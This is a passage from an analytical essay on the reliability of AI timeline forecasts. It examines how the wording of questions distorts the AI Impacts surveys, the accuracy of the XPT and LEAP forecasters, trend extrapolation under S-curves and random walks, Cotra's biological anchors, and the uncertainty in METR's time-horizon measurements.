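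AI Impacts words the question in two ways and assigns each respondent one of them at random. Half the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take to reach each. The other half see three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and give a probability for each. The researchers fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points, which gives a curve that rises from zero towards 1, and then average the curves. The published date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

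That date need not match anyone's opinion. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 0.95, 0.45 and 0.10. The average is 0.5, so 2047 becomes the group's date, although none of the three gave it even odds. The 2023 average gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, which could mean that most respondents thought this slightly possible, or that one in ten were sure of it and the rest ruled it out. The curve also has to approach 1 eventually, so the method can represent someone who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive only by placing her dates very far in the future.

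The four rounds gave these 50% dates, with the number of researchers whose answers AI Impacts used:

| Round | Researchers | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and got 2,052 replies, some of them from people it had invited by mistake. So the newest survey in the series was 21 months old when it was published.

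In 2016 researchers expected high-level machine intelligence in 45 years, and by the end of 2024 they expected it in 18. The forecast date hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Researchers were therefore not repeating the same comfortable number of years in each survey, which would have moved the date later every time. AI Impacts had enlarged its sample in the meantime, but the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else.

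### The same event, decades apart

The two wordings of the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) ought to produce the same date. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so a gap this large almost certainly comes from the wording. The gap is larger than the 13-year drop in the forecast between survey rounds that made the news. But both rounds used both wordings, so the drop can be real even if neither date is reliable.

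The last column of the table shows an even larger effect. AI Impacts asked some respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the 50% date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks, and in 2024 it was still 56 years later. This gap is puzzling because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation would be left.

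Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the gap. One possible cause is the order of the questions. Respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then thought of an existing job that would be among the last to be automated, and then gave a date for all occupations. People who have just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date. The instruction to assume no major disruption to science appeared only in the HLMI question, but that seems unlikely to account for most of a gap of nearly seventy years.

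In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion and made one up when asked. Someone who has spent her career helping robot arms assemble cars may never have considered when machines will do everything. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, which supports his suggestion.

A large sample does not solve this problem. If a thousand people guess the weight of an ox, some guess too high and others too low, and many of the errors cancel. But when a question's wording pushes everyone in the same direction, the average shifts too, and asking more people only makes researchers more certain of the wrong number. So anyone who quotes 2042 as the experts' date should be able to explain why it is a better answer than 2098.

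### Milestones that had already passed

The AI Impacts surveys also ask about narrower achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay, and some of these have happened. Alexander graded the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey about seven years later and found that the researchers' median dates had been too early for six and too late for six, the balance one would hope for from a median. The researchers had correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023. They had also been nearly sure that AI would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by the time of the grading, but it had not, and this was the only milestone that fell outside their 90% range.

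The researchers who answered in the summer of 2022 did far worse, although AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes a survey that used almost identical questions and the same two conferences. Nine milestones had been reached by the time Alexander graded the forecasts, all of them earlier than the researchers' median forecast. For eight of the nine, the researchers had given such an early arrival less than a 10% chance.

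AI had already met some of the nine milestones before the survey began. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion, and all three judges Alexander consulted agreed that it met the poker milestone. The 2022 respondents expected AI to reach that milestone in 2027. They also expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python and to sort unfamiliar objects into classes in 2025, but it had already done both in 2021.

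The survey's design may partly explain this. A respondent who sees a milestone on a list of future achievements might reasonably assume that nobody has reached it, or that the organisers mean something harder. Alexander therefore looked at five milestones that nobody had reached when the survey closed but that, in the judges' opinion, ChatGPT met about three months later. The researchers' median forecasts for those were between four and ten years away. They were not much better at predicting the order of the milestones than the dates. The correlation between the predicted and actual orders was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

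Much of the 2016 survey's apparent success may be luck. Between the two surveys, six years passed and the typical milestone date moved about three years later. If a researcher believed her original date, she should have kept it unless she learned something new. If she always answered "about six years", her date should have moved by six years. The actual shift was halfway between. Someone who says "six years" about anything moderately difficult will look accurate if AI happens to do it six years later, but will be far off if she gives the same answer just before it happens.

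These results count against using the surveys to predict when a particular achievement will happen. They are weaker evidence against the forecasts for HLMI, because its arrival depends on the hardest task rather than the typical one. But since respondents could not say whether a machine could already play poker, it would be odd to trust their date for a machine that can do everything.

### The 2022 tournament

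The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the one that asked about Bostrom's verdict on AGI, ran for four months in 2022. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes its design. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They worked through four stages, revising their individual forecasts in teams and explaining their reasons in writing. The organisers gave prizes for explanations that helped others forecast more accurately.

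The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This encourages participants to take the questions seriously, but it also discourages them from using information the others lack, because they earn more by matching the others' forecasts.

The participants answered 172 questions, and 38 had resolved by the time the Institute reported on their accuracy in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

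| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Both also overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

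So the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters in both fields, and were more accurate only where progress was fast. Their advantage on AI may have come from knowing about AI, or from specialists' general optimism about their own subject, which happened to be right about AI after 2022. Four AI results are too few to tell which explanation is right, though the climate results slightly support the second.

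Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. An invented example shows how this can happen even if one group is clearly better on AI. Suppose ten questions ask whether something remarkable will happen, and only one of the ten events occurs. A superforecaster who says 5% every time has an average Brier score, where lower is better, of (0.95² + 9 × 0.05²) ÷ 10, or about 0.093. An expert who says 20% every time gets (0.8² + 9 × 0.2²) ÷ 10 = 0.1, which is slightly worse, despite having given four times the probability to the one event that happened. If two of the ten events had occurred, the expert would have scored better, with 0.16 against the superforecaster's 0.18. Which forecaster scores better depends on how often remarkable things happen, and the two groups' disagreement about AI is largely about that.

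Individual members of both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. According to the Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The participants did beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the extended trend.

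### What one gold medal is worth

The Olympiad result allows a simple calculation of how much the experts' success should count. They gave the gold medal a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. The ratio of the two,

0.086 ÷ 0.023 ≈ 3.7,

is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters'. Suppose a reader had thought it equally likely that either group had the better view. After the medal, her odds are 3.7 to 1 in favour of the experts, or about 79%. A reader who had started out favouring the superforecasters by 4 to 1 would now be at 3.7 to 4, or about 48%, so she would have almost no preference.

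The ratio shows which group did better, but not whether either did well. On this question, the experts had a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have had a better score, 0.25, and a likelihood ratio of nearly 6 to 1 over the experts.

The four AI results together are stronger evidence than the medal alone, but they fall well short of the roughly 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying their ratios (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). Multiplying is only legitimate if each result would have been just as surprising after the others. A better language model improves at exam questions, competition mathematics and reading at the same time, so a superforecaster who had learned in 2022 that models would soon do well on one test would have raised her forecasts for the rest. It is also unclear whose view the results support, because few AI specialists took part, and only between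 five and nine of them answered the questions about when advanced AI would arrive.

Accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions would be most useful if it showed whose longer-range forecasts to believe when participants disagree. The AI specialists, for instance, put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times higher than the superforecasters did. The Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of such risks. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

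This doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant, because a real relationship is harder to detect when luck has a large effect on people's scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skill explains only a tenth of the variation in short-run scores and that its true correlation with beliefs about long-run risk is 0.4. Scores and beliefs would then correlate at about 0.4 × √0.1, or 0.13, which a study of 169 people could easily miss. More resolved questions would reduce the effect of luck, and the next large set is due in 2030. For now, nobody can cite this tournament as evidence that the best forecasters share their view about the end of the century.

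The longer-range answers also had problems. The superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI that could pass a list of tests much like Metaculus's was 2060, and the specialists' was 2046. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 there would be cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that would transform the economy as much. That is a harder target, so the answers could be consistent. But the same survey also asked how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year. The superforecasters' medians were 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, and the experts' were 16% and 10%. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2100 can't be lower. If everyone had answered consistently, the medians would have been consistent too, so at least some people in each group must have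 contradicted themselves.

### The panel that keeps answering

In June 2025 the Institute began a longer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel has more than 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. They answer new questions every month or so and will continue until 2028. Repeated questions show how their views change, and short-range questions let the Institute check their forecasts against outcomes.

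Some survey forecasts can already be checked, and the results resemble the tournament's AI results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth survey wave, which closed in December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on a programming benchmark by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The median forecast for 2026 was still too low, but the jump in ability was smaller than the percentages suggest.

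In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster forecast was 3.5, up from a starting value of 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

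The same wave produced the conditional median of 2050 for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that, on the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, which makes their overall chance about one in five. These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts survey, in which researchers gave even odds of HLMI by 2042, even though HLMI is a harder target than LEAP's AGI because it includes physical work and leaves no task out. LEAP does require a commercial product and a majority vote, which would add some delay, but probably not enough to put its AGI later than HLMI. Who answers and how they are asked seem to affect the date at least as much as what the machine has to do.

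Superforecasters have also gone from expecting advanced AI later than specialists do to expecting it sooner. In 2022 their date was 14 years later than the specialists'. In 2026 the superforecasters on LEAP put AGI three years earlier than the experts did, and they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. This isn't a clean comparison, because the people and the definitions differ. But LEAP also asked both groups twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, closing about half the gap. One would expect this if superforecasters begin with a strong presumption against dramatic change and then take the evidence seriously.

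### Votes reported as probabilities

An error in LEAP's first report shows how easily a survey answer can be misreported as a forecast. The Institute described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days. The survey asked what percentage of panellists, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, but the Institute reported that experts thought there was a 23% chance of rapid progress.

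When panellists predict what share of the panel will call AI progress rapid, their answers are not probabilities of rapid progress. Suppose one panellist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of her colleagues to be easily impressed and call it rapid. She answers 23%, although she thinks rapid progress has no chance. A second panellist thinks there is a 25% chance of progress so dramatic that 80% of the panel will call it rapid, and a 75% chance that only 4% will. If he reports the average vote he expects, he also answers 23% (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4%). If he reports the single most likely vote, he answers 4%. His view of AI is the same in both cases, and readers could not recover it from the results.

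Critics pointed this out, and by early December 2025 the Institute had corrected its report and public summary, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 AGI question avoids the mistake because it asks for a probability.

Another weakness was that the scenarios had no option below "slow". Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, so someone who expected much less than that by 2030 still had to choose it. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers outcomes beyond either end of the scale, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. If panellists disagree that much about what AI can do today, this must account for part of the disagreement in their forecasts.

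### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

A survey's choice of respondents can bias its results. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents in Müller and Bostrom's survey were attending a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. People who choose to work on AGI probably expect it sooner than most, and the AGI groups in that survey did give the earliest dates.

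AI Impacts avoids this by inviting authors from the whole field, but most of them don't reply. Suppose 15% of those invited respond, and 40% of the respondents expect HLMI by 2040. If none of the others expects it by then, the true figure for the field is 6%, and if all of them do, it is 91%. The 40% is a good estimate only if those who didn't reply think much like those who did. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of a difference between the two. Most groups had responded at similar rates, and the invitations had revealed little about the survey's subject. They also argue that enthusiasts can't have dominated the results, because so few respondents had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. This is a good argument against bias, but it weakens the claim that these are expert opinions about timing.

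Even a representative sample of authors can leave out important people. The AI Impacts researchers think that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at academic venues. Those staff have seen systems and results that outsiders haven't, but they also often have a financial interest in the public believing that AGI is near.

The available evidence suggests that this interest distorts ordinary employees' forecasts less than one might fear. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) compared academic economists, AI-company employees, AI policy researchers, very accurate forecasters and the general public. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual economic growth of about 2.5%. In LEAP's first three waves, 32 of 408 comparisons between groups of experts (7.8%) showed a statistically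 significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. But only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked at five of the leading AI companies, so the comparisons might miss a bias specific to those companies' employees. The groups could also agree because they share a mistake, since economists get much of their information about AI from the companies.

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, decades earlier than LEAP's median. He has an obvious interest in such a prediction, but he also has inside information, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic about the recent trend, while experts with less at stake were too pessimistic. A financial interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but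 it doesn't show that a forecast is wrong.

The people who pay for surveys may have their own concerns. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund financed the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, and Open Philanthropy also funds work to steer AI in a beneficial direction. Such a funder can influence which questions are asked more easily than it can influence how two thousand researchers answer them. This is a legitimate worry because framing affects the answers, but AI Impacts has published its questions and anonymised data, so critics can check the wording.

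Small polls need particular caution. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Some of the difference from the AI Impacts estimate of 2042 may reflect a real change in opinion, since those answers date from 2024, but the Cybernews definition is also much looser. And with 103 respondents, the reported 22% could easily be 15% or 30% in the wider population, even if Cybernews chose them at random.

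### Knowing the field and knowing how to forecast

Experts and superforecasters have different advantages. A machine-learning researcher may know why a method has stalled or which result is about to change the field. A superforecaster has practised turning vague impressions into probabilities, starting from base rates and revising in small steps. Hadshar notes that superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and that there is little evidence their advantage extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. Forecasting AGI involves all three, but AI researchers' daily work doesn't train them to predict when it will arrive either.

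Forecasting skill seems to help with AI, though less than with other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, which compared the site's forecasts with Laplace's simple rule. Metaculus improved on the rule by about 30% less on the 56 questions about AI than it did overall. AI may be harder to predict, or Metaculus may have chosen harder questions about it.

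Discussion between superforecasters and AI specialists does not reliably combine what the two groups know. During the 2022 tournament, the spread of dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% among the superforecasters but grew by 35% among the AI specialists. The superforecasters' growing agreement did not necessarily mean they were getting closer to the truth, since they had also converged on a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030, and AI results since then have mostly gone against them.

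Specialists have a better record than the superforecasters of 2022 at predicting what AI will be able to do in the next year or two, and the record gives some reason to expect faster progress than either group's median forecast. Readers shouldn't adjust new forecasts automatically, though, because both groups have now seen the same misses and the superforecasters have already revised theirs. Neither group has a record on AGI dates that would justify preferring its forecasts. A survey median is still a rough guide to what informed people expect, provided the reader treats it as uncertain by at least two decades or so, since a change in the question's wording can shift it by that much.

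Alexander warns that people who reject the surveys because of these faults usually go on to correct the date themselves. They move it later if they think experts fall for hype, or earlier if they think experts are stuck in the past, and regard the correction as common sense. Many of the researchers and forecasters had already tried to allow for both biases. The corrected date has usually had no such scrutiny, and it has no track record.

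## How far can trend and compute models be trusted?

Modelers, unlike survey respondents, have to write down the data, assumptions and arithmetic behind the date they give, so others can check each step. But a model can make a guess look like a result, especially when the guess comes in the middle of a long calculation.

### Two curves through the same data

Kurzweil's calculation is the simplest. He plotted how many calculations per second a thousand dollars had bought since about 1900 and extended the trend. In *The Singularity Is Near* he put the human brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which his trend reached around 2020. He chose 2045 for the Singularity because the trend implied that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The prices come from historical records, but the figure for the brain is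 a rough estimate, and no data support using a billion as the threshold for the Singularity.

The physicist Theodore Modis objected to extending the trend at all. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006) he argued that exponential growth in nature is the early part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Bacteria in a dish, for example, multiply until they run out of food. Modis had earlier fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to a list of milestones from the Big Bang to the internet, and he preferred the S-curve, on which the pace of change was already near its peak.

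The usual S-curve is the logistic,

L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time at which growth reaches half the ceiling. Suppose something starts at 1 and at first doubles every year:

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 970 |

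In year 5, someone whose measurements are off by a few per cent couldn't tell these curves apart. By year 10 the lower ceiling is obvious, but the curve has already reached half of it, and the higher ceiling still can't be detected. Early data therefore can't show whether there is a ceiling or where it is. Modis is probably right that no physical quantity grows exponentially for ever, but he can't tell from this when growth will slow.

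Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, but argued that a new one takes over when the old one slows, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced single transistors. This pattern has held for computing so far. For it to continue, someone must invent the next technology in time, and a price chart can't show whether that will happen.

### How fast the errors grow

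Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how well one can forecast a technology's cost just by extending its trend, without knowing anything about the technology. They treated the cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks accumulate. People who fit a straight line to a trend usually assume instead that a bad year is a temporary departure from the line.

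To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the average change over the last m years and extended it. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error, measured in units of the technology's own yearly volatility, is

(m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from the accumulated shocks. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the trend from only m years of data, because a small error in the slope matters more the further the trend is extended. With five years of data, the second bracket is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for a forecast ten years ahead. The typical error scales with the square root of the bracket, so a bracket 25 times as large makes the error five times as large.

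Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies by making a forecast from each past year, using only data from the few years before it. They made more than 6,000 forecasts this way, up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with range much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be with independent shocks, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. The model fitted well once they corrected for this, though they had chosen the size of the correction to match the same errors. There was some evidence that progress had been slower than forecast more than eleven years ahead.

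For example, solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the cost had been falling by about 10% a year. The model's central forecast for 2030 works out to about 15 cents per watt, but Farmer and Lafond still gave a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Trend forecasts would do worse in practice than they did in this test, because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that had not clearly improved. One of those was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive, and a forecaster in 1960 could not have known to exclude it.

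More elaborate models may not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested forecasts based on a technology's total past production as well as its past costs. These forecasts were only slightly more accurate than those from a simple time trend, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction.

AI is also outside the range these tests covered. The fastest improvement in Farmer and Lafond's data was in DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months, while the best-known measure of AI ability now doubles about every four months. The technologies that improved faster also tended to be less predictable. Costs and abilities are not directly comparable, but the pattern suggests forecasters should expect larger errors for AI than for solar panels.

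### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote *Draft report on AI timelines*, which many forecasters used as a starting point for the next few years. She asked when someone could afford to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used six biological comparisons, or anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹. The other four fell between these, and most concerned a neural network that uses roughly as much computation as a brain when it runs. She weighted each anchor by how plausible she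 found it.

She then estimated how quickly the computation would become affordable. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach a billion dollars in 2025, then double every two years until it approached 1% of the richest country's economy. Her median date was about 2050.

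A simplified version shows how the steps combine. The largest training run in 2020 used about 3 × 10²³ operations. If transformative AI needs 10³⁴ operations, the gap is a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁰, or 35 doublings. Cheaper hardware contributes 0.4 doublings a year, better algorithms another 0.4 and higher spending 0.5. At the combined rate of 1.3 doublings a year, the gap closes in 27 years, in 2047.

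Algorithms improved faster than Cotra assumed. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year instead of 0.4, which moves the date in the simplified version from 2047 to about 2035. Cotra had already moved her own median to about 2040 in 2022. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from models of this kind are now in the 2030s.

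Anyone can make this correction to Cotra's framework by replacing one number and repeating the calculation. The choice of anchor is harder to correct. With the original rates, a requirement of 10³⁰ gives a date of 2037 and one of 10⁴¹ gives 2065, and no experiment in 2020 could have shown which requirement was closer to the truth. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is little evidence of how much the other needs. Cotra said she used the anchors because she had no better evidence, which was true at the time. Forecasters have since mostly shifted their attention from the computation that goes into AI systems to the work the systems do.

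### How METR measures the length of a task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the measure METR is best known for. METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out the script among four files. One of the longer tasks, making a tool for testing financial trades run much faster, took eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR recorded how long the successful attempts took. AI models then attempted each task about eight times.

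For each model, the researchers fitted the curve

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the time a person needs and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h the bracket is zero and the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures how hard a task the model can do. As *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out, it is not how long the model can work unattended.

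β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon, which implies that doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by nearly half. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would complete 24-hour tasks about 35% of the time and tasks of two and a half hours about 80% of the time. If the curve held that far, the model would reach 95% only on tasks of around 25 minutes. Kwa and colleagues say they had too little data to measure such high success rates confidently.

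A 50% chance of success can mean that a model reliably does some tasks and reliably fails others, rather than that each attempt is like a coin toss. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. When a model tried the same task repeatedly, it always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases, while a simple version of METR's curve predicts about 60%. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks a model can do, so trying again often won't help.

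Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the best models rose from two seconds to 110 minutes, doubling about every 207 days. METR (2026) later revised its tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains the newest results, from November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have reached a horizon of about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

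### From twelve hours to a working year

In February 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A person works about 167 hours in a month, so reaching a one-month horizon takes

log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings.

A working year of 2,000 hours takes log₂(2,000 ÷ 12), or about 7.4. The dates then depend on the doubling time:

| Horizon | 89 days | 4 months | 7 months |
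|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 11 months (January 2027) | 15 months (May 2027) | 27 months (May 2028) |
| One working year | 22 months (December 2027) | 30 months (August 2028) | 52 months (June 2030) |

All three doubling times come from METR's data or estimates close to them, and they differ mainly in which years they cover. A forecaster has to explain why the speed-up since 2024 will end if they use the longest doubling time, or last if they use the shortest.

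The starting point is uncertain too. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." With a four-month doubling time, the one-month horizon is about five months away if the starting point is 66 hours and about twenty months away if it is 5 hours.

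Published ranges for such dates often leave out most of the uncertainty. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues gave mid-2029 as their central estimate for a one-month horizon, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They warned that the interval ignored most of their uncertainty, which came from possible changes in the trend and the difference between test tasks and real work. *The Customer Is the Builder* also extends the trend to months and years of work, and says its ranges reflect variation between models, not uncertainty about METR's tasks.

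The 2025 trend can now be partly checked. If the best horizon had doubled every 207 days from 110 minutes in April 2025, it would have reached about ten hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out. The reported figure is about forty hours, closer to the thirty-two or so that a four-month doubling time would have given. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but the long-run trend clearly underestimated progress on this measure. Kwa and colleagues had also said that if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, the one-month horizon would probably arrive by the end of 2027. They had little confidence in that trend because it depended on only seven models, but it has been more accurate than the long-run trend, which they trusted more.

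### How long is a long task?

Horizons of a week or a month depend on tasks that METR has rarely observed people doing. In the January 2026 version, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the times across all tasks were experts' estimates.

Even the measured time for a task depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human testers are such a small and biased sample that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace office workers.

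This criticism applies more to the horizon's level than to its growth. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. With a four-month doubling time, a factor of 5 would delay any given horizon by about 9 months and a factor of 18 by about 17 months. That error is serious when planning next year's budget but would hardly matter when choosing between 2030 and 2050. The doubling time would be wrong only if the bias were larger for long tasks than for short ones, which could easily be true because someone who knows a project well probably has a bigger advantage over a newcomer on a month's work than on a ten-minute repair.

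Equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty, either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared this with how long it took people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily with length beyond the tasks tested so far. If difficulty barely rises between week-long and month-long tasks, AI will progress from one to the other quickly, but if it rises steeply, progress will seem to stall.

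### What the arithmetic leaves out

If an AI reaches a one-year horizon in August 2028, it will be able to complete half of the year-long tasks in a suite of software work that METR can score. Getting from there to superintelligence would take several more steps, and doubling times don't help predict any of them.

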